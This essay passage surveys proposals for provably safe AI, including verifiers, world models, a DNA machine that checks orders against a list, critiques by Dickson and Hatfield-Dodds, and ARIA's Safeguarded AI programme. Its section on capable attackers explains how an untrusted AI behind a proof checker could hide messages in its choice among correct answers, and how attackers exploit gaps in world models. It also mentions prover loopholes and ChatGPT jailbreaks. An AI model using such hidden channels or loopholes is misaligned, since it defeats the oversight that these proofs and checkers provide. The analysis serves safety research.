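*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar division. Its agent rewrites its own tools and working methods, while a fixed version of Lean checks the mathematical proofs it produces. Lean guarantees that those proofs are correct, but not that a rewrite has made the agent better at finding them. After 15 generations, the agent had improved substantially but remained well below the best systems designed by people.

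The Darwin Gödel Machine made a different kind of improvement, such as a new editing tool, which changes what the language model does next. Zhang and colleagues note that a tool that helps in one setting may confuse the agent in another. Proving that the tool will help would require a precise description of how the model responds to it and of the tasks the agent will face. Researchers have not obtained a useful bound on the accuracy of even a small language model as a whole.

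*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee to a scheme for language models that improve themselves, but the axioms and the utility function still have to come from outside the system, however strong the prover is. If the utility function is flawed, a stronger prover could make matters worse by finding loopholes like the deleted markers sooner.

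## Proposals to prove that AI systems cause no harm in the physical world

A Gödel machine can prove that a change is useful only if somebody has described its environment and goals. Researchers working on "guaranteed safe AI" propose to write such descriptions for the real world. They want a mathematical model of whatever an AI system could affect, a precise definition of the harm it must avoid, and a proof that it avoids this harm. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. It appears feasible to prove that such a machine rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones, but nobody knows how to prove that it will never make anything harmful.

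### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier has to show that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper argues that testing is too weak for powerful systems. ChatGPT, for example, was evaluated in detail for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

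A verifier can check an AI system's outputs instead of the system itself, which can then be a neural network that nobody understands. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building this check into hardware. A drone, a laboratory machine or a computer chip would carry out an instruction only if it came with a proof that it complied with fixed rules. Even an untrustworthy AI system could write the proof, as long as it did not write the proof checker. A checker can be very small, and one for the formal language Metamath is 300 lines of Python.

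### Grades of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the steps on their scales:

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator learned from data that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification covers every possible world |
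| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | A formal account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A proved upper limit on the probability of failure can be useful even if the limit is above zero. Suppose the limit for a DNA synthesis machine is one in a million for each order. If the machine fills a million orders a year, the expected number of failures is at most one a year. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation.

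Their definition also allows a weaker guarantee, an estimate of the risk that approaches the true value as the verifier gets more computation. Like the theorem about UCT, this guarantees nothing about the result after any particular time. The estimate can get worse before it gets better, although Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that it at least becomes steadily more trustworthy with more computation. Suppose the verifier uses random samples to estimate the frequency of a one-in-a-million failure. Its estimate will usually stay at 0 for a long time. If the failure turns up in the 5,000th sample, the estimate jumps to 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times too high.

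Every grade of guarantee depends on the world model, unless the specification covers all possible worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple allowance for errors. If the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of going wrong at each step, and the system is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 1 in a million and one step per second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 92% after a day and practically zero after a year. The real risk may be much lower, but the proof no longer rules out a failure. Ammann suggests verifying a system for short periods and switching to a safe mode if it does not pass again. A backup controller could then take over, as in the simplex architecture. However, even if the proof is renewed every day, the total risk keeps growing unless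 somebody also uses new observations to correct the model.

### A machine that refuses listed sequences

Dalrymple and colleagues count DNA machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easier goals. Suppose biosafety experts have compiled a list $L$ of dangerous sequences. Let $d(w,\ell)$ be the number of places in which two sequences of the same length differ, and let $k$ be a safety margin. The specification could then be that for every order $x$,

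$$\text{the machine makes } x \;\Rightarrow\; d(w,\ell) > k$$

for every $\ell$ in $L$ and every stretch $w$ of $x$ that is as long as $\ell$. If the list contained only the made-up entry GATTACA and $k$ were 1, the machine would refuse CCGATTAGACC, because the stretch GATTAGA differs from the entry in only one place.

A program can apply this rule by comparing every stretch with every entry on the list. The proof that it does so correctly is an ordinary software proof and involves no biology, because the experts have already decided what belongs on the list. AI systems have proved harder theorems about larger programs.

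The machine must also make only what the program approved. To prove this, engineers need a model of its pumps, valves and chemistry, including how often they make mistakes. The margin $k$ helps, because an approved sequence differs from every entry in at least $k+1$ places. Suppose $k$ is 9, and each particular substitution of one letter for another has an independent probability of 1 in 3,000. The chance that a given stretch of a molecule turns into a given entry by accident is then at most

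$$\left(\frac{1}{3000}\right)^{10} \approx 2\times10^{-35}.$$

Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect an intruder and erase the machine's secret keys. If the pumps obeyed only commands signed with those keys, the machine would stop working once somebody broke into it. They also want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, which they list as an open problem. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

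A buyer also needs to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that checking this would require intensive and continuing physical inspections, which might themselves create security risks. Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system. This works well for software, but a valid digital signature shows only that a chip holds the right key, and the chip could be connected to different pumps. Ammann accepts that people would also have to trust the hardware. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for the British research programme she directs, lists matching proofs to systems among the programme's open challenges.

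Even with all of this in place, the theorem would cover only the entries on the list and sequences similar to them. The machine would still make a dangerous sequence that resembled none of them if someone requested it. A stricter design would refuse every sequence that a biosafety board had not approved, which would slow down legitimate research. Neither design affects what customers do with approved products, or what people make on machines without the check.

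### A machine that causes no harm

Tegmark and Omohundro also described a much more ambitious goal. In their scenario, an AI system that designs biological molecules would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues set a similar goal in one of their worked examples, in which a machine must reject any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another substance harmful to health. The machine must also accept sequences with beneficial uses.

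The specification now needs a definition of harm. If it forbids any harm to anyone, it rules out a medicine that saves one patient in 100 and injures one in 100,000. Ammann's plan for the British programme suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{make }x)-P(\text{harm}\mid\text{do nothing})\le\delta.$$

This definition allows the medicine, if the harm from leaving patients untreated also counts. But it can also allow a weapon. If another laboratory would certainly make the same dangerous sequence anyway, making it here does not raise the probability of harm. A definition based on causes could rule this out, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite several theoretical proposals for one. They acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general and that people disagree about borderline cases.

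The world model must also be far larger, because it has to predict what a new molecule does in a human body, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The same product may cure one person and poison another who takes too much. A proof could cover all of these outcomes only if the world model covered them, and no such model exists.

### A verified lander and an unverified landing

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that software bugs would not make the lander fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer.

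According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If verification removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall to about 40%. That would be valuable, but far from a guarantee of a safe landing.

Dickson also writes that no engineered system has a proof of the kind these researchers want for the physical world. Proofs about physical motion do exist. The proof for the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, for example, assumes that the pilot reacts in time. These proofs are consistent with his more careful prediction that guarantees will at best cover rough approximations of the world over short periods.

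He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated an unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year is about 26,000 times as long as 20 minutes. Even without the interactions between cells, simulating a body for a year would take about $10^{18}$ times as much computation.

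A chatbot that might spread misinformation is no easier to model, because its developer cannot know who will read an answer or where they will repeat it. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

Dickson's third objection is that a precise simulation needs precise measurements of the initial conditions. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at the same level of detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes, and people would still have to correct errors in the map by hand.

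A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks the ambitious claim and ignores the modest one, noting that checking a DNA order against a list doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a fair point about the list, but Dickson did not invent the ambitious claim. Dalrymple and colleagues make both claims in their paper, and the ambitious one appears in its worked example of a DNA machine.

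### Models that leave room for error

Ammann's main reply is that an imprecise world model can still support a proof if it never excludes anything that could really happen. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation.

Suppose a battery must stay below 50 degrees. The model's only assumptions are that the battery warms by at most 3 degrees per minute while charging, that it does not warm otherwise, and that the thermometer is wrong by at most 2 degrees. The charger checks the thermometer every minute and continues only if the reading is below 45. The true temperature is then below 47, so it stays below 50 until the next check. The proof covers every battery and thermometer within these ranges, so nobody has to measure the battery's state exactly. For devices whose limits engineers know, this answers the objection about initial conditions.

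Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. The verifier would check whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a body, and would reject the sequence if it couldn't rule this out. This would also block some useful gene therapies. But if a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 relevant surface proteins, the verifier would have only 30,000 pairs to check.

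The errors still add up. If the model wrongly clears a dangerous pair with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the proved limit on missing at least one dangerous pair among 30,000 is

$$30{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=30\%.$$

The rule also covers only one kind of harm. A toxin can be dangerous without infecting anyone, and in the worked example by Dalrymple and colleagues, the machine must also reject toxic substances. Ammann acknowledges that her plan is too hard for current capabilities and presents it partly as an illustration.

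Leaving room for error works badly when people are part of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the system to be safe for all of it. Somebody will eventually act outside a narrow range. But if the range includes everything people might do, the verifier would have to reject every text, because any text could lead a reader to hurt someone, and every useful molecule, because someone could misuse it.

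One comment on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another calls the idea that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". The battery shows that this dismissal is too sweeping, although a battery is much simpler than the systems in dispute. Ammann recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

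### Does knowing physics help?

Dickson doubts that physics, chemistry and biology have anything like a complete set of formal rules. In the paper he was criticising, Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that the best current theories of physics are probably completely accurate within certain limits. For instance, the effects of quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. A proof could start from these theories and include a requirement that the system stay within those limits.

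Knowing all the rules of a complicated system may not be enough to predict what it will do. A programmer knows every rule followed by the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, but cannot easily tell whether it will ever find one and open the safe. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that deriving world models from basic physics would take an immense amount of computation. They suggest building the models in layers, as scientists do when they treat water as a fluid instead of tracking its atoms.

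Engineers already use such layers for many devices. Omohundro points to handbooks that list the viscosity of lubricants and the loads that ball bearings can bear. These values come partly from theory and partly from experiments, and engineers use them to limit the probability that a machine fails. He would like engineers to prove the calculations formally. This is plausible for valves and locks, which, unlike the human body, are designed to behave simply.

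Dalrymple and colleagues add two general arguments. The first is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage, because other people can then check them. The second is that an AI system can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough, and that people could then build a sufficiently accurate model too. This is less convincing, because the AI system needs only one plan that works and could correct it along the way, whereas the verifier has to rule out every way an action could cause harm before approving it.

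### Moving the problem into the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that he likes formal verification but thinks some papers claim too much for it. In his view, guaranteed safe AI mostly moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality, and he would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He estimates, presumably with some exaggeration, that proving DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

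He also argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. This does not affect a verifier that checks only outputs, such as the program that compares orders with a list, but it does affect another part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. They expect that the most powerful systems people deploy will generally be ordinary code with a proof, written by other AI systems that extract what a neural network has learned. The attempts to explain small transformers show how far away this is. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that it may take a human-level AI to convert its own knowledge into code, which some researchers say would be too late.

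Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also doubts that people can avoid the risks of autonomous agents by building AI systems that only answer questions. A user could ask such a system for the best next action, send the answer to a robot and repeat. Hardware that checks every action before the robot moves would help only if the robot has it.

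### Capable attackers

The strongest argument for proofs is that capable attackers will find the mistakes that testing misses. Tegmark and Omohundro expect an advanced AI system to find any flaw, and to exploit it if the system or its user is malicious. Their appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem fails, but the practical argument does not depend on it. KataGo had played strong opponents for years before a program trained to beat it found its weakness with circular groups.

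This argument explains why a proof would be valuable, but it does not make one easier to find. A capable attacker will also look for whatever the proof leaves out, and the attack on WPA2 exploited such an omission. The formula $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ assumes that errors in the world model are occasional accidents, but an attacker can search for a situation in which the model is wrong and deliberately bring it about. A small $\varepsilon$ measured in ordinary use therefore gives little assurance against such an attacker.

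The AI system behind the checker may be the attacker, and could send a hidden message through its choice among several acceptable answers. If a task has 1,024 correct solutions, the choice can carry 10 bits, since $2^{10}$ = 1,024. Ammann proposes that the system also prove that its solution is the only one allowed. For example, the rules could allow only the first correct solution in alphabetical order. The system could then only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit per task, but this could still add up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 tasks.

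### The British programme changes course

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

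According to Ammann's 2026 plan, AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the programme's planned work on adapting machine-learning models. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, at least in time to matter. Without one, a malicious customer can look for a DNA machine that has no checker. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

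By May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications. According to Ammann's plan, the programme still has to produce convincing demonstrations. The plan cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, as evidence that verified software can withstand attack. HACMS put verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles such as a crewed helicopter, and the components withstood attacks by security experts.

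One of the new projects is Keystone, which includes researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the team is building verified software for running large language models. A failure in the software that runs a model could cut off many users at once or expose one customer's queries to another customer on the same processor. A proof could rule out these failures in the software, but it would not cover the model's output.

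Other researchers have moved in the same direction. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) announced that a newsletter about guaranteed safe AI was shifting its focus to AI security. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes the survey's question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. That goal is much closer to the list of forbidden sequences than to a proof that AI causes no harm.

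### What cheaper proofs settle

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees for even simple properties of software required a great deal of work from specialists. They expected AI to take over much of that work, and the software proofs of October 2026 support that expectation. AI tools can now help verify hardware designs too. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, one specialist describes using AI agents to verify a whole system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The author does not claim that other people would get the same result. But the amount of work a proof takes is no longer a good reason to dismiss the proposal for a DNA machine that checks a list.

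Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. His doubts were about models and specifications, where the evidence is less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents. When AI systems translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually follow the rules of the formal language but often have the wrong meaning.

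For the DNA machine, a translation of the rule into a formula might compare each complete order only with list entries of the same length, and so miss forbidden sequences within longer orders. The formula would look reasonable and a prover could show that the program obeys it, but a customer could get a forbidden sequence by adding one letter to the end. Ammann wants AI assistants to search for such counterexamples while people review the specification. This should catch many mistakes in the rule about the list, because anyone can see that the extra letter makes no important difference. Counterexamples to a definition of harm are harder to recognise when people disagree about what counts as harm.

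The same review finds that monitoring agents while they run is the most mature approach, and the only one with a demonstrated use in production. But its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. For example, an agent might cancel a patient's old prescription before the monitor blocks the new one, leaving the patient with no medicine even if the block was correct.

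Making proofs easier to produce also does not provide the measurements a world model needs. A prover can instantly calculate that an error rate of 1 in 100,000 per pair of proteins gives a limit of 30%, but only experiments can show whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100.
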